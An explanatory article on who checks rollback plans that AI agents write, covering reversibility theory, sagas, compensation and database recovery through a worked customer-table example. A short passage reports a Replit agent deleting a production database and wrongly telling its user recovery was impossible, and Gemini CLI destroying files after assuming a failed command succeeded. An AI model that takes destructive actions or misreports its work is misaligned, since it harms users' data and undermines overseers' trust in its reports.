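# When an AI agent writes its own rollback plan: who checks it, and how

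## What is a rollback plan, and what changes when the acting agent writes it?

A rollback plan is a set of steps for undoing a change to a computer system if the change goes wrong. Engineers write one before they alter a database, install new software or move a service to different machines. In many companies, a colleague has to read the plan before the work can start. Change managers, who run that approval process, call it a back-out plan.

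AI agents now make changes of this kind, and in many setups they also write the plan for reversing them. ServiceNow's *Change request plans AI agent*, part of a product for managing IT changes, drafts a change's implementation plan, back-out plan, test plan and risk analysis, and asks a user to approve each draft. This saves work, but it makes a problem worse that human engineers have always had in some form. A rollback plan matters most when its author has misunderstood something, and the plan may contain the same misunderstanding.

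### Agents, tool calls and state

NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for taking actions (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The model itself only produces text. When part of that text is a tool call, such as a database command or a request to an email service, the scaffolding runs it and passes the result back to the model. The "acting agent" is the model together with its tools, while it carries out a change.

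State is whatever a system retains from one moment to the next, such as the rows of a table, the files on a disk, or the list of who may open them. For agents, it helps to separate two kinds of state, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) does. One is the agent's own context and accumulated information. The other is the state of the world that the agent's actions have altered, which NIST calls "external state". Rollback plans concern this second kind. Undoing one kind does not undo the other. A user can wind a conversation back ten messages while the database stays as the agent left it. The reverse also happens, sometimes by design. *Planarian* (2026), a system that saves restorable versions of an agent's working environment, restores files and databases but leaves the agent's context alone, so that the agent keeps what it learned from the failed attempt.

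Every rollback mechanism leaves some consequences of an action in place. These external effects include an email that someone has read and a payment that has reached another bank. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that returns an agent's workspace to an earlier point, does not undo network requests or calls to outside services. Its snapshots also omit empty folders and most file permissions, so a rewind does not restore those.

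### An example: 100,000 customers

Suppose that a company asks an agent to tidy a table of 100,000 customers, in which one column holds each customer's full name. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) The agent does four things:

1. It adds two columns, one for the first name and one for the last name.
2. It fills them with the first and the last word of the full name.
3. It drops the full-name column.
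4. It emails 2,000 of the customers and asks them to confirm their names.

Its rollback plan is to join the two names again and drop the new columns.

This works for 97,000 customers, but the other 3,000 have names of three words or more. The split turned "Ana María López" into "Ana" and "López", so joining those gives "Ana López". The old column is gone, so nothing in the table shows that a word is missing. 150 customers correct their names before anyone at the company notices a problem.

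The fault is easy to overlook. Someone who ran the rollback and then checked ten random rows would find no damaged row about 74% of the time, and even a damaged row looks like an ordinary name.

A full rollback plan has three parts: the undo steps in order, the saved state they need, and the conditions under which they work. An undo step is one operation meant to reverse or offset one earlier operation. Saved state is a copy of the relevant data from before the change. The agent's plan has only undo steps. It relies on the new columns containing everything the old one did, and it has no step for the emails. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, sets a much higher standard. It defines rollback as a tested procedure, with a package that may include the earlier configuration, tool versions, and the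 steps for converting stored data back.

### Restoration and compensation

"Undo" can mean restoration or compensation. Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was. Compensation, such as a refund minus a fee, is a new action that offsets an earlier one and leaves a difference that the responsible party accepts.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever restores that state must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first requirement. The customer table fails the first because the agent saved no copy of the full names. If the company has a nightly backup, the agent may still fail the second, because permission to edit the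 table may not include permission to restore a backup. The third requirement fails as soon as a customer opens the email.

Compensation has a long history in database research. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed breaking operations that run long enough to delay others into sequences of shorter transactions, where possible. The database then guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that was completed. Cloud engineers still use the idea. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* describes a traveler who cancels a flight and may not be entitled to a full refund, and warns that compensation need not return the data to its original state.

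The company can only compensate for the 2,000 emails, by sending a second message that explains the first. The shortened names, such as "Ana López" in place of "Ana María López", are also a leftover difference, but nobody at the company has agreed to it, so the join is a failed restoration rather than a compensation. Real plans often combine restoration and compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint together with compensating actions for whatever has already taken effect.

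The 150 corrections are later work, meaning legitimate changes that other people made after the agent's action and before its rollback. Microsoft cautions that restoring the original data can overwrite such changes. In the example, reloading the old names from a backup repairs all 3,000 damaged rows but wipes out the corrections. The agent's own plan joins whatever the two columns now hold, so it keeps the corrections but leaves the rest of the damaged names as they are. Which result counts as correct depends on a definition that has to account for other people's work.

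Microsoft also advises designers to mark the points of no return in a workflow and to put irreversible steps after all the critical checks. By that rule, the emails should have gone out after someone had compared the new columns with the old one and before anyone dropped the old column.

### Six jobs that one model may hold

Talk of an agent "handling its own rollback" runs together several pieces of work, which different people or programs could do.

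| Job | In the customer example |
|---|---|
| Writing the action | Splitting the names, dropping the old column, sending the emails |
| Writing the undo | Joining the names, dropping the new columns |
| Writing the test of the undo | Choosing some names and trying the split and the join on them |
| Deciding to use it | Judging that the lost middle words justify a rollback |
| Running it | Carrying out the undo steps on the live table |
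| Reporting that it worked | Telling the company that the names are back |

Existing systems combine these jobs in different ways. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, described an early system in which one model can write the action, the undo and a small test database on which to try both. They conceded that a model-written undo comes with "no guarantees". Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives more of the jobs to a single agent. According to AWS, its Ops Agent proposes an operation together with its rollback steps, checks that the operation is safe to apply, runs it once a person has approved it, and then confirms that the problem is gone. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, reports that the agent was first allowed to make changes on August 25, 2026, and that it will not take some actions even with the operator's approval, such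 as deleting a database table or a server.

Deciding to roll back is a separate job from carrying out the rollback. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the acting agent is told to call a rollback tool when, for example, recent steps rest on an assumption that now looks wrong. The agent can give the tool only a reason, and the request itself cannot change the environment. Designers can also take the undo away from the acting agent entirely. *POLAR* (2026) contrasts SagaLLM, where a language model writes the compensating actions in advance, with STRATUS, where a separate undo agent keeps a list of what the other agents have done and reverses it. POLAR derives the recovery steps from a structured description of how operations relate to each other, and shows them before anyone approves the action.

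There are decent reasons to let the acting agent write the rollback plan. Microsoft points out that compensation is hard to generalize because it depends on what the application did and on having enough information to offset it. The agent that made the change already has much of that information in its context. It can also write a plan in seconds for small changes that a busy engineer would have made without one.

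### When the plan shares the mistake

The trouble in the customer example is that the split and the join both assume a name consists of two words. If the same model also writes the test, it will probably try names like "John Smith", which are unchanged after being split and rejoined, so the test will pass.

After two incidents in 2025, Vanlightly raised a general concern in *Remediation* that the failure that causes the damage also spoils the agent's attempt to repair it. In one incident, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that works through typed commands, tried to create a folder. The command failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and moved a user's files one by one to a place that did not exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked in the folder it had never made. In the other incident, an agent from the software company Replit deleted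 a production database and told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

Two incidents cannot show how common this is, and many rollbacks have nothing to do with misunderstanding. If the disk fills up halfway through a correct change, the agent's account of what it did may be accurate and its undo steps may work. The worry applies when the agent was wrong about the data, the command or the task. A plan can still fail in those cases even if it passes every test that simulates problems like a full disk.

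Three kinds of check might catch such a plan, or make it unnecessary:

- **Transactional guarantees.** A transaction is a group of operations that a system guarantees to complete together or leave without effect. The database keeps what it needs to reverse an unfinished transaction, whatever the agent has assumed about names.
- **Independent verification.** An independent check does not rely on the acting agent's model, its account of events or its credentials. A separate program could run the split and the join on a copy of the real table and compare every row with the original, which would expose all 3,000 losses.
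- **Human review.** A person reads the action and its rollback plan before anything runs, and may or may not think of middle names.

A check can't recall a sent email, so for actions with external effects, it is useful only if it happens beforehand. Combining checks also helps, but less so if they tend to miss the same errors.

### How little agent research covers rollback

Research on agents offers little basis for comparing these checks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys work up to June 2026 on agents that keep memory and other state between tasks. Of the 435 works it covers, 269 dealt with retrieving stored state, 200 dealt with writing it, and only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

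The 27 is an estimate. When a second person labeled a sample of the works, the two coders agreed on the rollback label for only 11 of the 19 works that either had given it. The figure also combines three abilities: reverting a change to the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues judge the last to be even rarer. But even if the true number were several times higher, rollback would still be far less common than storage and retrieval.

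The subject has drawn more attention since then, with *AgentRewind*, *Planarian* and *POLAR* all appearing between August and October 2026. The survey found that none of the 27 works reported how often recovery succeeds after something has corrupted the state, how much data it loses, or how much time and computing it takes. Database engineers have standard measures for these, but the research on agent memory had not adopted them.

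## When does a rollback count as correct?

Measuring how often recovery succeeds requires a definition of success. "The system is back as it was" is an incomplete definition because it doesn't specify which features have to match or account for anything other people did in the meantime.

### Returning to an equivalent state

Call the agent's action P and its rollback R, and write P(s) for the state that results from running P in state s. The basic definition of a correct rollback is then:

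R(P(s)) ≈ s, for every starting state s.

The sign ≈ means "is equivalent to". Two states are equivalent if they agree on everything that someone has decided to observe. Suppose the agent in the customer example had kept a copy of the full names, and its rollback re-created the dropped column and filled it from the copy. Many databases put a new column at the end of the table. Staff who look up customers by name would notice nothing, but an old import program that relies on column order might start writing addresses into the name column. So the rollback is correct unless column order is one of the things observed.

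Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, reserve the word "rollback" for perfect reversals, which leave no evidence of the action or its reversal. If money is sent to another account and back without a fee, someone who looks only at the balance would see no difference, but they point out that this fails the standard because the account now has two transfers in its history.

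Companies rarely want a rollback to restore every detail of the earlier state. They normally want the audit log to record both the change and the rollback, so a comparison that included the log would fail every rollback recorded there. Waghmare and Sufi dealt with this by specifying what they would compare. For SQLite, a small database program, they compared the structure and rows of the tables but not the layout of the file on disk. For Git, which stores successive versions of files, they left out timestamps and Git's internal record of where each branch used to point.

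The agent can also make a mistake in choosing what to observe. If it counts two tables as equivalent whenever every customer has a first and a last name, its faulty rollback passes the check for all 100,000 customers.

### Why some actions have no undo without saved state

A rollback that uses no saved state can be correct only if P never turns two non-equivalent states into the same state. For example, two customer tables might be identical except that one contains "Ana Ruiz Soto" where the other contains "Ana Soto". After the agent splits the names and drops the old column, both tables contain (Ana, Soto). Any rule for rejoining the names, however capable the model that writes it, has only that table to work from, so it produces the same name in both cases, and that name is wrong in at least one of them.

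The converse also holds in principle. If P gives different results for non-equivalent states, each result has only one possible origin, up to equivalence, and R can be the rule that leads back to it. But such a rule can exist without anyone being able to carry it out. For example, encrypting a file destroys no information, but someone without the key can't recover the file.

Saved state solves the problem by giving the rollback a second input. If m(s) is what the agent saved before acting, the requirement becomes R(P(s), m(s)) ≈ s. This is possible whenever m(s) differs between non-equivalent states that P turns into the same result. The saved state can be much smaller than a full copy. In the example, the middle words of 3,000 names would be enough. If k non-equivalent states all lead to the same result, telling them apart takes at least log₂ k bits. For example, an agent switching off a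 light needs to save one bit if the light might have been on or off, and nothing if it was certainly on.

Agents should save more than the minimum they think a rollback needs. An agent that assumes every name has two words will conclude that splitting a name column into first and last names loses nothing, so it will save nothing. A full copy of the column takes more storage, but it works even if the agent is wrong about what its action destroys.

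### One undo for all states, or one for each

Much of this theory comes from AI planning, the study of programs that find sequences of actions to reach a goal. In STRIPS, a standard notation in that field, a state is a set of facts, and an action has preconditions, facts it deletes and facts it adds. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states S if the same sequence of actions undoes it from every state in S where it can run. Ordinary reversibility is weaker because the undo sequence may depend on the starting state.

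The weaker property is of little use for rollback. Any customer table can be repaired by typing the original names back in, so by that standard the agent's change is reversible. But whoever chooses the edits has to know the original names. Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *On Reversing Actions*, note that the state to return to is in general unknown, which distinguishes the problem from ordinary planning. An agent undoing its own work can nearly always come up with plausible edits, but they will lead back to the state it believes it started from, which may not be the actual one.

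Under uniform reversibility, whether an undo is correct depends on the set S. The split and the join are a correct pair if S contains only tables in which every name has exactly two words. Faber and colleagues let a logical formula, φ, define such a set. In a rollback plan, φ is the part that gives the conditions under which the undo steps work. If the plan's writer includes φ, other people can test it against the data. A query that counts names of more than two words would return 3,000.

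That query has to run before the old column is gone, because the two-word condition concerns the state before the action, and nothing left in the table afterwards shows whether it held. In *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber also define undo sequences that work only under a condition, but their condition concerns the state after the action, so an operator can still check it when a rollback is needed.

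The same paper gives an example of an undo that works even when the action goes wrong. An agent throws a toy block towards a target, and the block may land anywhere. Wherever it lands, the agent can undo the throw by carrying the block back to where it started. This works because the throw command includes the block's starting place, so a record of the command also serves as saved state.

Some actions can be undone by the same sequence of steps in all states. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, proved that if an action's preconditions fix the earlier value of everything it changes, such a sequence must involve only variables that appear in those preconditions. In their example, a truck drives from A to B on one-way roads, and the precondition is that the truck is at A. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, those two drives undo the trip regardless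 of the rest of the state. If no route leads back, the trip can't be undone. If trucks may enter only unoccupied places, the same two drives work only when C is free, which the original precondition doesn't mention.

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues extend the result to general action templates, such as "drive any truck from any place to another", in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*. Part of their proof is a general form of the argument about Ana Soto. They take two states that differ in one fact and a sequence of actions that overwrites that fact. The sequence produces the same final state from both, so it can lead back to at most one of them.

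The theorem also applies to everyday database commands. The agent can undo "Move customer 512 from the trial plan to the paid plan, provided she is on the trial plan" without any saved state. "Move all trial customers to the paid plan" looks just as harmless, but afterwards nobody can tell the former trial customers from those who were already paying. To undo it, the agent needs a list of the customers it moved.

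None of this yields a general-purpose checker. Chrpa and colleagues note that deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning itself, and Morak and colleagues show that for action templates with arbitrary logical conditions, no algorithm can decide it in every case. A more basic limitation for AI agents is that the proofs assume each action is described correctly. If an agent misunderstands what a command does and describes it wrongly, a proof based on that description doesn't show that the actual command is reversible.

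### Interruptions and repeated runs

A change P can stop partway, for example when a connection drops or a disk fills up, so its rollback R has to work after a partial execution as well as a complete one. If s is the starting state and Pₖ is the first k steps of P, then R(Pₖ(s)) ≈ s should hold for every k, including k = 0, when nothing has run yet.

Suppose the agent's program crashes after filling in the new columns for 60,000 of the 100,000 customers. The old full-name column is intact, so the right rollback is to drop the two new columns. If the agent instead follows its plan and writes the joined names into the full-name column, the rollback itself replaces 40,000 good names with blanks. It also cuts the middle words out of about 1,800 others, if the longer names are spread evenly through the table.

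The rollback can stop halfway as well. Whoever sees the error message may not know how far it got, and will probably run it again. The second run should therefore end in the same state as one complete run, whether or not the first one finished. For complete runs this is R(R(t)) ≈ R(t), a property called idempotence. "Set the balance to $50" is idempotent, but "Refund $10" isn't, because running it twice gives the customer $20 unless the payment system recognizes the repeated request.

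### Work that others did in the meantime

Restoring a saved copy of the old column meets the basic definition for all 100,000 names, and it can also be safe to run twice. But like reloading a backup, it overwrites the 150 corrections. This does no harm if the customer only put back a missing word, because the saved name has that word too, but any new surname a customer reported is lost.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, supplied a criterion that catches this. They were writing about compensating transactions, the amending operations that sagas also rely on. In their terms, a compensation is sound if the final state is what the later work alone would have produced. With W for the later work, this becomes:

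R(W(P(s))) ≈ W(s).

If nobody has done anything since the action, W changes nothing and the formula reduces to the basic definition. With the 150 corrections, W(s) is the old table plus the corrections. Restoring the saved column fails because it produces s, which lacks the corrections. The agent's own join also fails, because it leaves at least 2,850 names damaged.

A better rollback splits each saved name again and compares the result with what the two new columns now contain. If they match, nobody has edited the row, and the rollback restores the saved name. If they differ, it joins the two columns to keep the customer's version. But if a customer confirmed that she preferred "Ana Soto", the rollback would still replace it with the saved name, because confirming it didn't change her row. Only a separate record of confirmations would show her choice.

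Later work also forces a choice between two ways of writing an undo step. Say an agent adds 100 loyalty points to an account by mistake, and the customer then earns 20 more. Subtracting 100 gives the right balance, while restoring the balance saved before the mistake loses the customer's 20 points. But restoring the saved balance has two advantages over subtracting: it is safe to repeat, and it works even if the agent added 1,000 points when it believed it had added 100. A cautious undo step can check whether the balance is still what the agent left, restore the saved balance if it is, and otherwise stop and ask someone.

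Subtraction works here because the two changes are independent. The customer would have earned the 20 points anyway. But later work often depends on the mistake. Colombo and Pace describe a transfer of 100 euros into account A and another of 90 euros from A to B. Without the first, A might not have had enough money for the second. If the first transfer was an error, and the bank would have refused the second without it, the strict criterion requires the bank to reverse the second too, along with anything B's owner did with the money.

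Database researchers call such a chain of reversals cascading aborts, and Korth and colleagues proposed compensating transactions to avoid them. Their model allows several types of correct compensation, from a traditional undo to special-purpose operations designed for one application. A bank might let the 90 euros stand and treat the shortfall in A as a debt. The bank and its customers must decide whether that is acceptable, and an agent can't determine this by inspecting the database.

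### Five classes of reversibility

The formulas don't account for who is allowed to run R or for people outside the system. Waghmare and Sufi account for both in their three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state (m(s) in the notation above), existing authority to write it back, and no outside party that has seen, received or acted on the change.

From these requirements they derive five classes of action. The examples in the table are tools for Git and SQLite that they rated.

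| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes no external state | Showing which file changes are ready for the next saved version |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that the agent may write and no outsider has seen | Saving a new version of the files in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that reaches a state the responsible party accepts | Creating a database table, since deleting it can leave an empty internal table behind |
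| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access rights, credentials and availability | Clearing the set of changes prepared for the next version, since adding the files again may pick up different contents |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Running a database update that takes effect at once, with no copy of the old values |

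The last example shows how much a class depends on preparation. The update can move from R4 to R1 if the operator has the system save the old values, specifies how to restore them and how long to keep them, and confirms before the update that the copy exists. In the customer example, dropping the full-name column would also be R4 without a copy and could be R1 with one. The emails would be R4 either way, because Waghmare and Sufi don't allow anyone to lower the class of a disclosure.

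The classes describe a call that succeeds as requested, so they don't cover the half-finished split. They also don't measure harm. Waghmare and Sufi stress that an action someone can compensate for later may still hurt people first.

*POLAR* also has five levels, but unlike R0 to R4, it separates actions with an exact inverse from those whose inverse works only while some condition holds. It has two levels for irreversible actions, one for using something up and one for effects outside the system. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1, and a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The people who write the reversibility rules for a given field also set the weights behind these scores. The paper describes a derived undo sequence as a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed". *POLAR* has no counterpart to R3, which covers undos that need an administrator's help. This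 omission matters when deciding what an agent may do unattended, because the agent cannot run such an undo by itself.

### Deliberate disclosure and incidental notification

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is least settled on how to account for people learning of a change. Their specification puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Many other actions send notifications as a side effect, such as moving a meeting in a shared calendar, which may email everyone invited. The specification classifies these actions only by whether the change itself is recoverable.

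The rule is practical because office software sends notifications about nearly everything. If each one counted as a disclosure, most useful actions would be classed as R4 and the classes would no longer distinguish much. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the requirement that no outside party has seen the changed state. It also makes the class depend on a message's purpose, even though the consequences may be the same. The agent's 2,000 emails asking customers to confirm their names are R4. If the customer system had automatically sent the same people a notice reading "Your name is now Ana Soto", the edit could still count as R1, although just as many people would have read something false.

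Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification may choose a higher class, and that the boundary needs clearer guidance. In their own review, Sufi rated 148 tools that already had a draft class, putting 67 in a higher class and six in a lower one. R1 held 31 of the sampled tools in the draft but two in Sufi's ratings. The ratings differed partly because of assumptions about outside observation, and also because of disagreements about who can perform the recovery and whether to count possible failures. The review can't show which set of classes is better, since Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved AI-proposed ratings in batches.

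A company that uses the classes could assign each type of notification to one by asking what a recipient might do after reading it. If a meeting has been moved by mistake, a second notice restoring the old time usually corrects the first. But a customer who is told that their account has been closed may go to a competitor before anyone reopens it.

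## How do databases undo work without trusting the program that did it?

The agent in the customer example saved no copy of the names because it assumed that splitting them lost nothing. A database avoids this problem while a transaction is open by keeping every value that the transaction overwrites. It takes those values from the table itself, so the program's assumptions about them don't matter. If the transaction fails, or the program cancels it with the command ROLLBACK, the database undoes the changes from its own records, without any undo instructions written by the program.

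Atomicity means that a transaction either commits in full or aborts without effect. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described two ways to achieve it. A database can leave old values in place and add new versions beside them, which is how PostgreSQL, a widely used database, reverses changes to rows. Or it can overwrite the old values after copying them to a log.

### The write-ahead log

A database changes its tables in memory first, because memory is much faster than disk. It copies the changed pages (fixed-size blocks of a table) to disk later. A power failure wipes the memory. The disk may then lack changes from committed transactions and may contain changes from unfinished ones.

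To repair both faults, the database writes a log record for every change, with enough information to undo or redo it. Under write-ahead logging, the undo information must reach the disk before the changed page does. If the database wrote the page first and the power failed before it wrote the undo information, the disk would hold "Ana López" and the old value, "María", would be lost. A transaction counts as committed only when all its log records, including the one that marks the commit, are on disk.

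*ARIES*, a 1992 paper by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, presented a recovery method based on such a log. IBM built the method, to varying degrees, into DB2 and several other systems.

### Recovery through two crashes

Suppose an agent removes the middle names of three customers in one transaction, while a clerk corrects a phone number in another. The log reads:

| No. | Written for | Page | Contents |
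|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database | – | Checkpoint: no transaction is running and the disk is up to date |
| 2 | Agent | 10 | "Ana María López" becomes "Ana López" |
| 3 | Agent | 11 | "Juan Carlos Ruiz" becomes "Juan Ruiz" |
| 4 | Clerk | 12 | 555-0101 becomes 555-0199 |
| 5 | Clerk | – | Commit |
| 6 | Agent | 12 | "Mary Ann Smith" becomes "Mary Smith" |

Then the power fails. All six records are on disk. The database had copied page 10 to disk after record 2, but not yet the new versions of pages 11 and 12. When it restarts, it makes three passes through the log.

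In the first pass, called analysis, the database reads forward from the checkpoint and finds that the agent's transaction never committed and that pages 10, 11 and 12 may be out of date on disk.

The next step is redo. Each page stores the number of the last log record that changed it. Page 10 has the number 2, so the change in record 2 is already there and the database skips it. Pages 11 and 12 have older numbers, so the database repeats records 3, 4 and 6. The table now contains the agent's three unfinished changes and the clerk's phone number, which had existed only in memory and in the log.

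Repeating the agent's changes before reversing them puts the database in exactly the state it was in when the power failed. This ensures that every change the undo pass reverses is present. That matters because a log record may hold an operation, such as "add 5", instead of an old and a new value. If the 5 had never been added to a balance, subtracting it would create a new error.

In the undo pass, the database works backward through the agent's transaction. Every record includes the number of the previous record from the same transaction, so the database goes from record 6 to 3 to 2 and restores the old name each time. The phone number on page 12 stays, because record 6 covers only the name.

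Each of these undo steps is also a change, so the database logs it too, in a compensation log record. This record holds the undo step and the number of the next record to undo:

- Record 7 restores "Mary Ann Smith" and points to record 3.
- Record 8 restores "Juan Carlos Ruiz" and points to record 2.

Now the power fails again before the database restores Ana's name. At the next restart, analysis finds that the agent's transaction is still unfinished and that its latest record is 8. Redo repeats whatever the disk lacks, including the undo steps in records 7 and 8. The undo pass then reads record 8, follows its pointer to record 2, restores "Ana María López" and writes record 9, which shows that nothing is left to undo. It doesn't undo records 6 and 3 a second time, and it never reverses an undo step. Each of the three changes therefore gets only one compensation record, however often the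 power fails.

The write-ahead rule also covers a failure in the middle of a step. If the database had restored "Juan Carlos Ruiz" in memory but lost power before record 8 reached the disk, the restored page couldn't have reached the disk either. Neither the log nor the page on disk would show the step, so the database would do it.

Other systems of the time had weaker safeguards. According to Mohan and colleagues, IBM's IMS could undo the same change several times, and DB2, AS/400 and NonStop SQL could also undo their own undo steps, which caused "severe problems" for customers. ARIES keeps track of its progress, so it can safely resume a rollback even when the steps would be unsafe to repeat.

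### Where the guarantee ends

Gray illustrated the limits of a log with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let Theseus undo his walk in, but it could not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

Gray calls an action "protected" if the system can and must undo it when the transaction aborts, as with an ordinary database update. An action is "real" if nobody can undo it, as when a machine dispenses cash. Gray also classed the commit as a real action. The system therefore guarantees undo only for changes inside the database, and only until the transaction commits.

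In PostgreSQL, the agent could carry out the first three steps of the customer job in one transaction: adding the two columns, filling them and dropping the old one. Until the agent commits, ROLLBACK restores the full-name column, including every middle name, even though nobody made a copy. But someone has to run ROLLBACK before the commit, and an agent that assumes every name has two words will see nothing wrong and commit. After that, ROLLBACK can't restore the column, and the plan's only undo is the agent's faulty join.

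The guarantee ends sooner in some other databases. MySQL, for example, commits automatically when it receives a command to add or drop a column, so the same ROLLBACK would restore nothing. An agent that assumes MySQL behaves like PostgreSQL will write a rollback plan that looks sound but has no effect.

The emails are outside the database, so ROLLBACK can't undo them in either system. If the agent sends them and then cancels the transaction, 2,000 customers will receive a request to confirm names that are no longer in the table. The usual remedy is to postpone the effect. When a transaction deletes a file, for example, ARIES waits to erase it until the transaction is certain to commit, rather than copying the file's contents into the log. The company could likewise have the agent store its emails in a table as part of the transaction, and let another program send them after the commit. A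 rollback would then remove the unsent emails along with the transaction's other changes. If a mistaken change commits, however, the emails about it will still be sent.

A company could try to get more protection by keeping the transaction open for longer. While it is open, locks stop others from changing the rows it has changed. No later work can build on those rows, so restoring the old values also satisfies the criterion for a sound compensation. But anyone else who needs to change those rows has to wait, and in PostgreSQL, dropping a column stops others from even reading the table until the transaction ends. An agent may take minutes to compose its next command, and longer if a person has to approve it, so few companies could leave a busy table locked while the agent works.

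### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas avoid the long wait because each step of the job, T₁ to Tₙ, commits separately and releases its locks. For each step, the application's author also writes a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tₖ₊₁ fails, the database rolls it back in the ordinary way, and the system then runs Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁ and so on down to C₁.

The customer job could run as this saga:

| Step | Compensation |
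|---|---|
| T₁: add the two name columns | C₁: drop them |
| T₂: fill them from the full name | C₂: empty them |
| T₃: drop the full-name column | C₃: re-create it by joining the two names |
| T₄: send the emails | C₄: send a second email that explains the first |

Suppose the email service is down, so T₄ fails before any message goes out. The system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁. They must run in that order because running C₁ or C₂ first would delete the names that C₃ needs. If a good saga system crashes partway through, it resumes where it stopped. Every mechanism works as designed and the system marks the job as reversed, but 3,000 customers have lost part of their names because C₃ was wrong.

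An agent that writes its own undo has the same role as a saga's author. The system can guarantee that each compensation runs in the right order and takes effect completely or not at all, but the author decides what the compensation does.

In *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) require users to vouch that the compensations they write return the stored data to its earlier state if nothing else is running. They also assume that every step is well tested and has no bugs. That assumption is reasonable for an online shop's checkout, which runs the same steps thousands of times. But an agent often writes a compensation for one particular change, and it may first run in an emergency. Even for ordinary software, Stonebraker and colleagues estimate from experience that 90% of an application's code handles errors and unexpected failures.

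A compensation also has to account for changes other people made after its step committed. In one of their examples, the system has to reverse a 10% raise after the employee has received another raise of $5. Suppose the employee earned $20 an hour. The mistaken raise makes it $22 and the later one $27, but the correct figure is $25. Subtracting the original $2 gives the right answer, while dividing by 1.1 gives $24.55. If the later raise was 5% instead, the pay is now $23.10 and should be $21. Dividing by 1.1 now gives the right answer, and subtracting $2 gives $21.10. Neither formula works in both cases, so whoever writes the compensation has to anticipate which kinds of later changes are likely.

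Compensations can also change the wrong records. If a step gives everyone in the toy department a raise, and someone joins the department before the undo, a compensation that again selects everyone in the department will also cut the newcomer's pay.

The compensation must eventually succeed as well. If a colleague has meanwhile created a new full-name column, C₃ may fail with the same error every time, and the saga can go neither forward nor back. Stonebraker and colleagues have a person handle cases that are too complex for the system. If the connection to an outside service drops, the system may also be unable to determine whether a payment went through. It can safely resend the request only if the service detects duplicates. Otherwise, it has to compare the current balance with the balance before the payment and the balance expected after it. If the current balance matches neither, the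 system can't determine what happened.

Despite these problems, sagas are often the practical choice. In experiments with an online shop, Stonebraker and colleagues found that sagas processed more orders than running the whole workflow as one transaction when many customers competed for the same items or when steps took a long time. The single transaction was better when few customers competed. Agent systems now borrow from both traditions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) logs an agent's tool calls and compensates for them in reverse order. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) records an outside call before making it, so that the system doesn't blindly repeat the call after a crash.

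### Tracing the damage after a commit

Once a transaction commits, a database preserves its changes even if they were a mistake. Liu and Hao, who studied attacks on databases, point out that traditional recovery never undoes committed transactions, although a commit doesn't show that the effects are desirable.

A company can restore a backup from before the mistake and rerun all the legitimate transactions that came after it, but Rhujittawiwat, Ravan and colleagues note that the database is unavailable until this finishes.

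Ammann, Jajodia and Liu (2002) proposed restoring only the damaged part of a database. They had malicious transactions in mind, but the method also works for honest mistakes. It marks the bad transaction and every later one that read a value the bad transaction had written, then the transactions that read values from those, and so on. The repair then restores each value that a marked transaction changed to the last one written by an unmarked transaction.

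Suppose the agent in the log example had committed its three shortened names. A mailing program then copies "Ana López" into a table of shipping labels, and a purchase earns Ana 20 loyalty points. The mailing program read a damaged name, so the repair also undoes the label. The purchase read only the points balance, so Ana keeps her 20 points if the system tracks individual values rather than whole rows.

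Suppose Juan Carlos Ruiz sees "Juan Ruiz" on the website and changes it to "Juan Carlos Ruiz Gil". If the website reads the old name in the same transaction that saves the new one, the repair marks the correction as damaged and throws it away. The correction survives if the transaction saves the new name without reading the old one. Juan Carlos did the same thing in both cases, but tracing follows what programs read, which is only a rough guide to what people relied on.

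Ordinary recovery, such as ARIES, logs changes, but tracing also requires a record of what each transaction read. The idea is older than the 2002 paper. Gray wrote in 1981 that Davies and Bjork had already proposed keeping such chains of dependencies, but that the expected slowness discouraged most people who looked at it. Later versions of the method by Ammann and colleagues let new transactions run during the repair. In *ODAM*, Luenam and Liu built a working version for commercial databases.

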